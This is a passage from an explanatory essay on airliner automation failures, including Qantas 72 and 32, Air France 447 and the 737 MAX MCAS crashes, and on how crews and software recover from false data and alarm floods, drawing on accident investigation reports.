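An *alarm flood* occurs when operators get more alerts in a short time than they can read and rank. In the two minutes before the first dive, the cockpit voice recorder picked up at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings. The alerts continued until landing, and the crew could not silence them.

Airbus aircraft have a central monitor, called ECAM, that displays alerts and the steps the crew should take. On the A330, it sorted the alerts into three levels.

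- *Level 3* alerts were red and required immediate action.
- *Level 2* alerts were amber. The crew had to know about them but did not have to act at once.
- *Level 1* alerts, also amber, only required the crew to keep watch.

Messages with higher levels appeared first, and within a level the newest message went to the top. The screen had room for seven lines. This works well when a few things fail. On Flight 72, however, many messages of the same level kept disappearing and returning to the top of the list, and the crew could not keep up with the scrolling.

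Ranking alerts by severity and recency also does not identify a common cause. Many of the alerts came from healthy systems that had received bad data from unit 1. Over the satellite phone, Qantas maintenance staff noticed that the faults all seemed to involve unit 1, but they did not recommend switching it off. The one message that would have solved the problem was recorded 33 minutes after the fault began, long after both dives. The ATSB therefore thought it more important for the unit to detect its own faults than for Airbus to redesign the monitor. Letting crews suppress messages might reduce distraction but could also hide information they needed.

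### Qantas 32: an engine bursts

Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after takeoff the crew heard two bangs. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013) traced the bangs to a badly made oil pipe in one of the left engines. The pipe had cracked, and the leaking oil caught fire. The heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc spun faster until it burst.

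One large fragment passed through the left wing and a fuel tank, cutting wires. Another cut wires under the fuselage, including the backups for some of the systems the first had damaged. The FAA had revised its guidance on burst engines after Flight 232, but the damage to the A380 exceeded what the guidance predicted. The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the slats that help the wing produce lift at low speed, some of its braking and the ability to dump fuel.

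Press accounts disagree about the number of alerts, and World of Aviation repeats a figure of more than 50. The ATSB's summary refers only to "a multitude" of messages. Many of the faults had their own procedure, but nobody had written one for all of them together. In Hopf-Weichel's scheme, this was a partly predictable emergency.

Even the first alert was hard to follow. ECAM displayed an engine overheat warning, with instructions to reduce that engine's thrust to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning then appeared for a second or two and disappeared, and the 30-second wait began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried each of its two fire extinguishers twice. They moved on without confirmation that either had worked.

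### Fifty minutes in the air

The crew considered returning to Singapore at once. But the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle near the airport while they worked through the messages. They kept reviewing this decision and checking how much fuel remained. They requested about 30 minutes from air traffic control but needed about 50.

The procedure for the failed engine included transferring fuel between tanks. After later messages about further faults in the fuel system, the crew declined to transfer any more. They did not know whether the system was still sound, and a transfer could have sent good fuel into a leaking tank. The second officer had gone into the cabin to look at the damage and seen fuel streaming from the left wing in a trail about half a metre wide. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot had pointed out the leak on the in-flight entertainment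 screen, which showed the view from a tail camera.

By declining the transfer, the crew accepted that one wing might become heavier than the other. Airbus later tested this in a simulator with one of the pilots from the flight. The pilots could control the aircraft at every fuel imbalance they tried, and rated the effect on handling as minor. During the flight itself, the crew had tested the handling before the approach.

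The crew made this narrow departure from the procedures because they had a specific reason to doubt a step. They worked through the rest of the list, and the ATSB concluded that they had followed standard procedures and practices. Their success therefore gives little support to the idea that good crews abandon the checklist in a crisis.

### The landing calculation

The aircraft was about 41 tonnes above its maximum landing weight and had damaged brakes. To estimate the landing distance, its software multiplied the normal distance by a factor for each failed system and added a safety margin for ordinary variation in how pilots land.

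The additional pilots entered nine failed systems into a laptop, along with the *maximum* landing weight. The program returned "no result" because the distance it had calculated was longer than the runway. They tried again with the *actual* weight, which was higher, and the program calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare.

A heavier aircraft should need more runway. The result came from the way the program applied its safety margin. At or below the maximum landing weight it applied the margin once for each failure, so nine times here. Above that weight it applied the margin only once. If D is the distance after allowing for the failures and c is the margin, the two formulas are

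at or below the maximum weight: D × c⁹

above the maximum weight: D × c.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1.05. The first formula adds 55% to the distance and the second adds 5%. That difference can easily outweigh the effect of 41 extra tonnes. In this case the crew corrected one of the computer's inputs rather than overruling the computer. They got a more favourable answer, partly because of a quirk in the program.

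The A380 stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. The captain had not used maximum braking throughout, and Airbus calculated that with full braking the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres.

### What five pilots added

Flight 32 happened to have five pilots in the cockpit: the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a senior captain training to assess other pilots, and another senior captain supervising that training. The last three inspected the damage, talked to the cabin and worked on the landing calculation while the captain flew and the first officer went through the messages.

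The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way. They might have taken longer or dropped some less important tasks, but the ATSB considered this unlikely to have affected safety. It did not test this view by giving the same failure to a two-pilot crew. If the view is right, the time available mattered more than the number of pilots. The crew had that time because the aircraft could still fly, and the autopilot, which still worked, flew it while they dealt with the messages.

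The crew also had to keep listening to the alarms. During the approach, a warning that the aircraft was losing too much energy sounded twice, and the captain added thrust both times. Airbus later confirmed that both warnings were genuine, unlike the stall warnings on Flight 72. A crew or computer that ignored warnings during an alarm flood would therefore have made a mistake on Flight 32, even though doing so would have been right on Flight 72.

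The emergency continued on the ground. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one left engine would not shut down because its controls were damaged. Evacuating by slide would have been quick, but the ATSB cites an NTSB study in which 8% of people in emergency evacuations were injured. Firefighters were already covering the fuel with foam, so the crew had the passengers leave by stairs on the other side and kept cabin staff ready at the remaining doors in case the slides were needed. Nobody was hurt. The airport had no procedure for stopping a runaway engine. Firefighters tried water, which failed, and then foam, which stopped the engine about three hours after landing.

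### The A320 that corrected itself

JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico on 30 October 2025. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the NTSB's account, reports that the air was smooth, the weather was clear and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew then diverted to Tampa.

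JetBlue told the FAA that one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) was faulty and that it had replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. According to the BEA's preliminary notice, the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another.

In late November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. The European regulator ordered airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before flying passengers again, and most needed only a return to an earlier software version. The link to radiation is Airbus's explanation, and the BEA's notice does not give a cause. The ATSB had considered a similar explanation for unit 1 on Flight 72, that a high-energy particle struck a chip, but it did not have enough evidence to decide.

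In the JetBlue case, the autopilot recovered from the dive without help. The A330's autopilot could not have done this because it had already disconnected. A software fix can also reach thousands of aircraft within days, much faster than airlines can retrain their pilots, but a software fault can spread just as quickly. The remedy on the A320 was to undo an update. Airbus had also introduced the flaw behind the Qantas 72 dives while correcting something else, when it rewrote the angle-of-attack rules in 1991 and 1992 to solve a problem it had found in flight tests.

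### Could a machine have done the same?

The two Qantas flights involved different skills. Both are sometimes cited to argue that only people can handle such failures, but that argument is weaker for one skill than for the other.

One skill is distrusting a sensor or computer that appears healthy. The captain of Flight 72 did this by comparing instruments, and software can do the same. If the flight computers had taken the middle of the three readings, they would have used 2.3 degrees throughout and the aircraft would not have dived. Airbus had avoided that method because two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong together, which would make the middle reading wrong. But the ATSB lists other checks that would have prevented or weakened the dives, such as limiting how fast each reading could change, or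 comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

The existing software was also better than any pilot at most of this task, since it checked the readings 25 times a second and filtered out almost all the spikes. The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they did not find the switch that would have isolated the unit, and they could not override the dives. Flight 72 is therefore poor evidence that people are better than machines at spotting bad data.

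However, better voting logic is easy to specify after the accident. Neither Airbus nor the maker of the unit had foreseen repeated spikes, so the pattern was out-of-distribution for the software, though it involved no learning. The flaw had gone undetected for more than 28 million flight hours, and it caused failures rarely enough to meet the certification standard. The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found it by testing all types of input in every mode, especially when the software switches modes. A developer who wants to remove the pilot should be able to show that kind of testing, because a good record in service may only mean that the bad pattern has not yet occurred.

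The other skill is declining a procedure that no longer fits the situation. Flight 32 is stronger evidence for a human advantage in this skill. A program that carried out every fuel-transfer step as written could have moved fuel into a damaged tank. The crew declined because they knew the steps were written for a sound fuel system and had evidence that theirs was damaged. Some of that evidence came from looking out of a window and was not available to the aircraft's computers.

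A machine might still be able to do it. The tail camera recorded the leak, and software could in principle recognise one and block a transfer. It could also estimate whether an unbalanced aircraft would remain controllable, as Airbus's simulator did afterwards. Nobody has tested on this case whether a machine would do these things if its designers had not thought of this particular damage. A fair trial would give the machine and a crew the same damaged aircraft, with some instructions that had become unsafe and others that were still essential, and count how often each followed the right ones.

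## Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects without warning

Less than eight months after the Qantas 72 dives, the crew of another Airbus A330 had to fly with false data. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when its airspeed displays failed. At first, no display was wrong for much more than a minute, and the engines and controls worked throughout. But the crew let the aircraft stall and never recovered, and all 228 people aboard died. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

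### Ice in the speed sensors

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, which are tubes that face into the airflow. Each probe measures the total pressure, p_t, which includes the push of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure, p_s, of the surrounding air. If ρ is the density of the air, the speed at low altitude is roughly

V = √(2(p_t − p_s) / ρ).

At cruising speed the computers also correct for the compression of the air, but the principle is the same. If ice blocks a probe, p_t falls towards p_s and the calculated speed falls towards zero.

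The A330 measures its airspeed with three heated probes. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, although no ice builds up on the outside. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. Until then, the speed reading is wrong, and so are other readings that the computers calculate from it. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet with an indicated speed of 272 knots. If ice reduces that reading to 97 knots, the displayed altitude drops by about 300 feet, and a headwind of 30 knots appears as a tailwind of 249 knots.

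Airbus and Air France already knew about the problem. Air France had fitted a different model of probe to the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed earlier cases and decided not to make the change compulsory.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left for a rest break eight minutes before the failure. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 807 hours on the A330 and the related A340, while the other copilot, who was monitoring, had 4,479. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy, and neither copilot had trained to fly as a pair without a captain.

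| Time (UTC) | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled right. The pilot flying took control and moved the sidestick back and left. |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The nose was rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft | The left speed display recovered and read 223 knots. The pilot flying had pushed forward after his colleague asked him to descend, but the aircraft was still climbing. |
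| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | A continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back. |
| About 2:11:10 | About 38,000 ft | All three speed displays agreed again. The aircraft reached its highest point and began to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 ft | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped. |
| 2:12:02 | About 31,000 ft | The engines were at idle. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushed forward, and the stall warning started again. |
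| 2:14:28 | Sea level | The aircraft hit the water with its nose 16 degrees up. |

At first, the pilots probably needed to make only a few gentle corrections to keep the wings level. The BEA simulated the flight with no sidestick movements after the disconnection and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly further to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

Startle or the false loss of 300 feet on the altitude display may explain the pilot's first hard pull, but it is harder to explain why he kept pulling. He had wanted to climb out of the cloud before the failure, and he may have been concentrating on the roll. He also seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. More than a minute and a half into the emergency, he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes. The right response to a stall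 is to lower the nose, but none of the three pilots ever mentioned the stall warning.

### A warning that stopped in the stall

After the A330's computers rejected the airspeed readings, they switched to a mode called alternate law. The crew still had a stall warning but had lost the automatic stall protection, which had helped put Qantas 72 into its dive. The warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle in cruise. Each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, so an aircraft in steady flight can slow by roughly 40 knots before the warning sounds.

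The stall warning's threshold depends on speed, so the blocked probes affected the warning too. It sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for about a second or less each time. The second warning ended early, probably because all three speed readings had dropped, which raised the threshold to an angle of attack of about 10 degrees. The monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" He may have dismissed such a brief warning as false.

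The problem became worse in the full stall. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning. Airbus chose this rule because the sensors need enough airflow to work, and it prevents false alarms. But Flight 447 was falling with its nose up at an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots even though the probes were clear.

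When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The warning could stop when he raised the nose. Lowering it was the correct action, but from his seat it appeared to cause the warning, and on at least two occasions he pulled back after the warning returned. This flaw made a late diagnosis much harder, though it may not have decided the outcome, because the BEA thought the aircraft was probably already beyond saving when the captain returned.

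### What made the handover bad

The autopilot disconnected within about two seconds of the first fault in the airspeed readings. In the next two seconds, neither copilot touched a sidestick, and the aircraft rolled to more than 8 degrees. The automatic throttle had just reduced power to slow the aircraft for turbulence. When the throttle disconnected, the engines stayed at 84% of their reference speed, which was too low for level flight, which required about 95%.

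The alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message gave the cause. The flight computers had rejected the airspeed readings because they conflicted, but the central monitor, ECAM, displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and the change of control mode. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the pilots' fear of flying too fast. Another alarm, for leaving the selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

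The controls also responded differently. In roll, the sidestick now moved the control surfaces directly, so the pilot had to correct every disturbance himself. In pitch, the computers still held the flight path much as before, so small corrections in roll and pitch called for a different touch. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder as the speed falls, but the A330 in alternate law could slow into a stall without any pull on the stick, so the pilot lacked that cue.

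The flight directors, green bars on the main display that a pilot follows to hold a chosen path, were also misleading. They vanished and reappeared several times, and when they returned before the stall, they indicated a climb. The pilot flying may have been following them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching them off, but nobody did.

The failure was not novel in the strict sense, because a procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed. The crew were supposed to disconnect the automatic systems, set a pitch of 5 degrees and a recommended thrust, and then look up more exact values. Both copilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the stream of ECAM messages. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they knew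 one was coming. They noticed that the speeds were wrong but did not connect this with the procedure, so they had to work out what to do without it.

### Other crews with the same failure

The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, at five airlines. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all 13. The stall warning sounded in nine, and one aircraft's speed reading was invalid continuously for three minutes and 20 seconds. No crew lost control, and all later got the autopilot back. Most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude. Five descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

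None of these crews appears to have carried out the procedure. Four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. They survived mainly by holding a normal cruise attitude, or descending, until the readings came back. This is good evidence that pilots can survive the handover, but weak evidence that they can diagnose the fault. The 13 cases also can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, because the investigators left out several others that lacked enough data.

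At least one other crew reacted to an autopilot disconnection with a violent pull like the one on Flight 447. On a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. When stall warnings followed, they pushed forward so hard that they briefly produced negative g, enough to lift unbelted passengers from their seats. Pushing forward made a large difference, and they kept control with the altitude varying by less than 600 feet.

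ExpressJet Flight 4291 lost its air data in a different way. On 11 May 2015, the Embraer ERJ-145 was flying from Houston to San Luis Potosí, Mexico, when both air data computers, which turn pressure readings into speed and altitude, failed. The crew landed safely. According to AeroInside's *Expressjet E145 near San Antonio on May 11th 2015, unreliable airspeed* (2015), a replacement aircraft completed the trip the next morning, 15 hours late.

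Losing both computers may be easier to recognise than a minute of ice, although it sounds worse, because a display that has plainly failed is a clearer signal than one showing a believable but false number. The ERJ-145 also has conventional controls, so the crew did not have to adapt to a new control mode. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Canadair CRJ-200ER C-FFJA, Friday 17 June 2022* describes a similar case in which a Jazz crew lost all air data on both pilots' instruments while climbing out of Toronto. They declared an urgent situation and turned back. The instruments recovered on the way, but the crew landed anyway.

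Partial failures can distract a crew from other faults. In Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-600-2B19 Challenger 850 D-AJOY, Sunday 13 March 2016*, the pilots noticed that their airspeed readings disagreed but missed that their attitude displays did too. They did not complete the checklist and switched between data sources several times.

### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, while *surprise* is a reaction to something unexpected, even if it is silent. The air-safety magazine HindSight (2022) explains surprise using the idea of a *frame*, the mental picture that connects pieces of information and gives them meaning. To recover from surprise, a pilot has to find a better frame, and stress makes this harder. Flight 447's copilots faced both a sudden alarm and a situation that made no sense to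 them.

In laboratory studies, startle disrupted simple movements for up to about three seconds and more complex ones for up to ten, and it could impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. On Flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. If the laboratory figures apply to a cockpit, the copilots had to diagnose the failure while their thinking was impaired.

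Martin and colleagues measured the effect in a flight simulator by startling airline pilots during an approach. Startled pilots started a missed approach (giving up the landing and climbing away) about five seconds late. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute loses almost 60 feet in that time. That loss matters near a runway but would matter little at cruising altitude, where the longer impairment of thinking is more dangerous.

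Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, compared how pilots recovered from stalls they expected and stalls that surprised them. When surprised, the pilots followed the recovery procedure less well, even though they knew it. A pilot who passes a predictable simulator check may therefore still fail when the same event is unexpected.

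### Training for the unexpected

In a later experiment, the same research group tested whether less predictable training helps. They had two groups of ten airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled very differently from their usual jets. Each pilot practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. The researchers told one group what would fail and repeated the same failure several times. They gave the other group a changing mixture of failures and explained each new one only after the pilot had experienced it.

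In the main test, one engine gradually lost most of its power and then the rudder became much less effective. The pilots had practised both failures separately but had not worked out how to land with both at once. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in the air. The varied group also used much less thrust at low speed, where uneven thrust could overpower the controls.

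Another test in the same experiment is closer to Flight 447. After takeoff, the airspeed display began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Neither group had practised this failure, and varied training made no clear difference. The pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, though its slow growth made it hard to notice. The training seems to have helped pilots apply learned principles to a new combination of faults, without making them better at handling unfamiliar faults in general. The test also came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

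The researchers also tested a routine called COOL, for "calm down, observe, outline, lead". The pilot relaxes physically, then checks the basic instruments, describes the problem and decides what to do. In a simulator, pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions than a control group, but their immediate responses to the failures were poorer. The routine may be useful once the aircraft is stable, but it is risky if a pilot starts it before dealing with an immediate danger. Airlines could probably find time for such training, because EASA's test of a startle-management technique on forty KLM pilots fit into the time slot of a normal training session.

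Detailed knowledge of the automation also matters. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, put ten A330 crews in a simulator with a fuel leak masked by a failure of the automatic fuel management. How well the crews coped varied considerably. Better technical knowledge and a clearer grasp of the diagnostic procedures improved performance when the crew also trusted the automation to a suitable degree.

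### Keep the autopilot, or repair the handover?

Some people conclude from Flight 447 that automation should keep control because humans recover poorly from sudden handovers, and the accident gives this view some support. The copilots destabilised an aircraft that would have flown almost level without their inputs. The correct response was to hold a set pitch and thrust, which software could have done using the motion sensors, which were still working.

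The A330's existing autopilot could not safely have stayed connected, because it needed airspeed. In two of the 13 other cases, pilots re-engaged it when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. In two cases the automatic throttle stayed on, and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%. To keep the automation in control, Airbus would have had to design and test a separate mode for flight without airspeed.

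The opposing view is that people could have handled the failure if Airbus had designed the handover better. The computers already had enough information to display a plain message that the airspeeds were unreliable. The flight directors could have stayed off until a pilot turned them back on, and the stall warning could have kept sounding when the measured speeds were low. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and make training in high-altitude stalls compulsory.

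A clear message would have come too late to prevent the first pull on the sidestick, which began within seconds. It could still have helped during the next 40 seconds, when the monitoring pilot was searching ECAM for an explanation and the aircraft was still recoverable. The 13 other flights are evidence that a sudden handover is not usually fatal, but their crews did not use the procedure, which suggests that a better manual alone would not be enough.

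The evidence best supports combining the two remedies. Software could hold pitch and thrust for the first minute or so and display the cause, so that the pilots have time to understand the situation before taking over. Engineers similarly have to decide how many seconds of notice a driver needs in a car. Failed airspeed displays have also become a test for pilots flying an airliner alone.

Without a pilot to take over, holding steady for a minute would not be enough, because the longest continuous loss of valid speed readings in the 13 cases lasted more than three minutes. The software would have to keep flying safely for at least that long, and avoid using the speed readings again merely because two wrong ones agreed.

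## The Boeing 737 MAX: one fault, three crews

When Air France 447's speed data became unreliable, its autopilot disconnected. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX instead kept acting on false data, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to stop it. Between October 2018 and March 2019, three crews faced versions of the same fault. The first crew landed safely, but the other two flights crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

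### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Regulators do not allow an airliner's pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

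MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevators are hinged. Pilots adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing it. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull constantly to stay level.

The original logic, as described in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), had four steps.

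1. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If one sensor's angle of attack exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches. If the angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

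The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare them, whereas the A330 computers on Qantas 72 at least compared three. If the sensor in use was stuck at a high reading, step 3 never happened. Each time the pilot trimmed the nose up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree activation took about nine seconds.

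The false angle also set off warnings before MCAS activated. The captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and kept going. Messages appeared because the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS had no warning of its own, so the crew could notice it only from the turning trim wheel, the dropping nose and the increasing pull needed on the column.

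### Lion Air 043: a recovery that taught the next crew nothing

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX after repeated faults. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings, and photographs offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

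A message that the two sensors disagreed would also have helped. Boeing had certified the MAX with such a message, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error, judged that it did not affect safety, and put off the fix until the next software update.

Flight 043 then left for Jakarta. When the stick shaker started, the captain held the pitch and thrust steady, handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. The engineer had told him about the new sensor, and KNKT thinks this may have helped.

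After the flaps retracted, the aircraft failed to climb properly three times. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that it was diving, and the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he later reconnected it, the nose dropped again, so he switched the motor off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

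It took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They knew what was moving the nose but not why, because neither the manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

The crew continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker still going, which KNKT calls highly unusual. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light about the feel of the controls. He didn't mention the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he thought was caused by the speed problem. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, which could not fix a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, and released the aircraft.

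### Lion Air 610: a handover between pilots

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with 189 people aboard. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the earlier faults. The same warnings began at lift-off, and the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not do them, and he took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and begin reading it. The checklist did not cover the stabiliser, and one of its steps required a stable aircraft.

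MCAS first activated less than two minutes after takeoff. The captain trimmed the nose back up, and the crew extended the flaps again. This stopped MCAS, although they could not have known it would. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it each time and roughly held his altitude.

The captain had found a response that worked for a while, but he did not explain it to the first officer, who was busy with the checklist. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload by changing their heading eight times. The crew had reported a flight-control problem but had not declared an emergency.

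About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to fly but did not mention the constant trimming. The first officer then trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds in total, while the software trimmed nose-down for more than 20. He eventually pulled with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending. His training records included several comments about difficulty handling the aircraft. Even so, the handover had much the same flaw as the autopilot's handover on Flight 447, because he was not told what it took to keep the aircraft level.

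### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, then the fault again

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. According to the NTSB, the new text warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. Pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

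Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement, then all of the next one, but the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down.

The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser stayed where it was, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim commands, which means the electric motor was connected again. Five seconds later MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived.

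| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| What the crew could know | A new sensor, but nothing about MCAS | Log entries on earlier faults, but nothing about MCAS | A manual change describing the fault, four months old |
| Alerts | Stick shaker; speed and altitude disagreements | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
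| Main response | Cut out the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Countered MCAS with electric trim, then changed pilots | Cut out the electric trim while still out of trim, then reconnected it |
| Time in the air | About 1.5 hours | About 11 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Outcome | Safe landing | All 189 died | All 157 died |

Lack of time does not explain the loss of Flight 610, though it may have mattered on Flight 302. The crew of Flight 610 had more than nine minutes between the first MCAS activation and the crash, over twice as long as the crew of Flight 043 needed to understand the problem. Flight 043 had a third pilot and a briefing about the sensor, but three flights are too few to show which of these explains its recovery. Chandra and colleagues reviewed both accidents and three other flights. They concluded that experience and time pressure affect how well crews cope, but described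 their observations as somewhat speculative.

### Where the investigators disagree

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to false sensor data. Flightradar24 notes that the probable cause concerned only MCAS.

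The NTSB took part in the investigation because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. The Ethiopian bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. The agency objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and it later disputed several individual findings (NTSB, 2023). France's BEA also published separate comments.

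In its investigation of the first crash, Indonesia's KNKT called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also examined maintenance, training and teamwork in the cockpit. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's report. This broader approach is more useful for judging recovery. MCAS created both emergencies, but another crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft, so the software alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

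### A safety assessment that counted on recovery

Before certification, Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It chose "major", a class for unlikely faults that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Only the two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required a detailed analysis of how failures, alone or in combination, could cause the fault. KNKT thinks such an analysis could have revealed that a single failure was enough to activate MCAS by mistake.

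Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and would follow their memorised procedures. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing also expected pilots to treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it and started again five seconds later, so the movement was not continuous.

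Boeing had pilots test the fault in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the stick shaker activating or the instruments disagreeing. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim out each one.

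The investigators' accounts differ on how far the stabiliser moved in the simulator tests. The NTSB reports that the tests included MCAS moving it to its maximum limit. KNKT reports that the tests covered only the 0.6-degree limit, not the full 2.5 degrees.

On the real flights, the pilots reacted quickly, but the NTSB concluded that the responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. The captain of Flight 610 pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation. This didn't stop MCAS, which ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. On the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them. The captain of Flight 043 responded within two or three seconds, but his crew needed minutes to find the remedy.

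### Where three seconds came from

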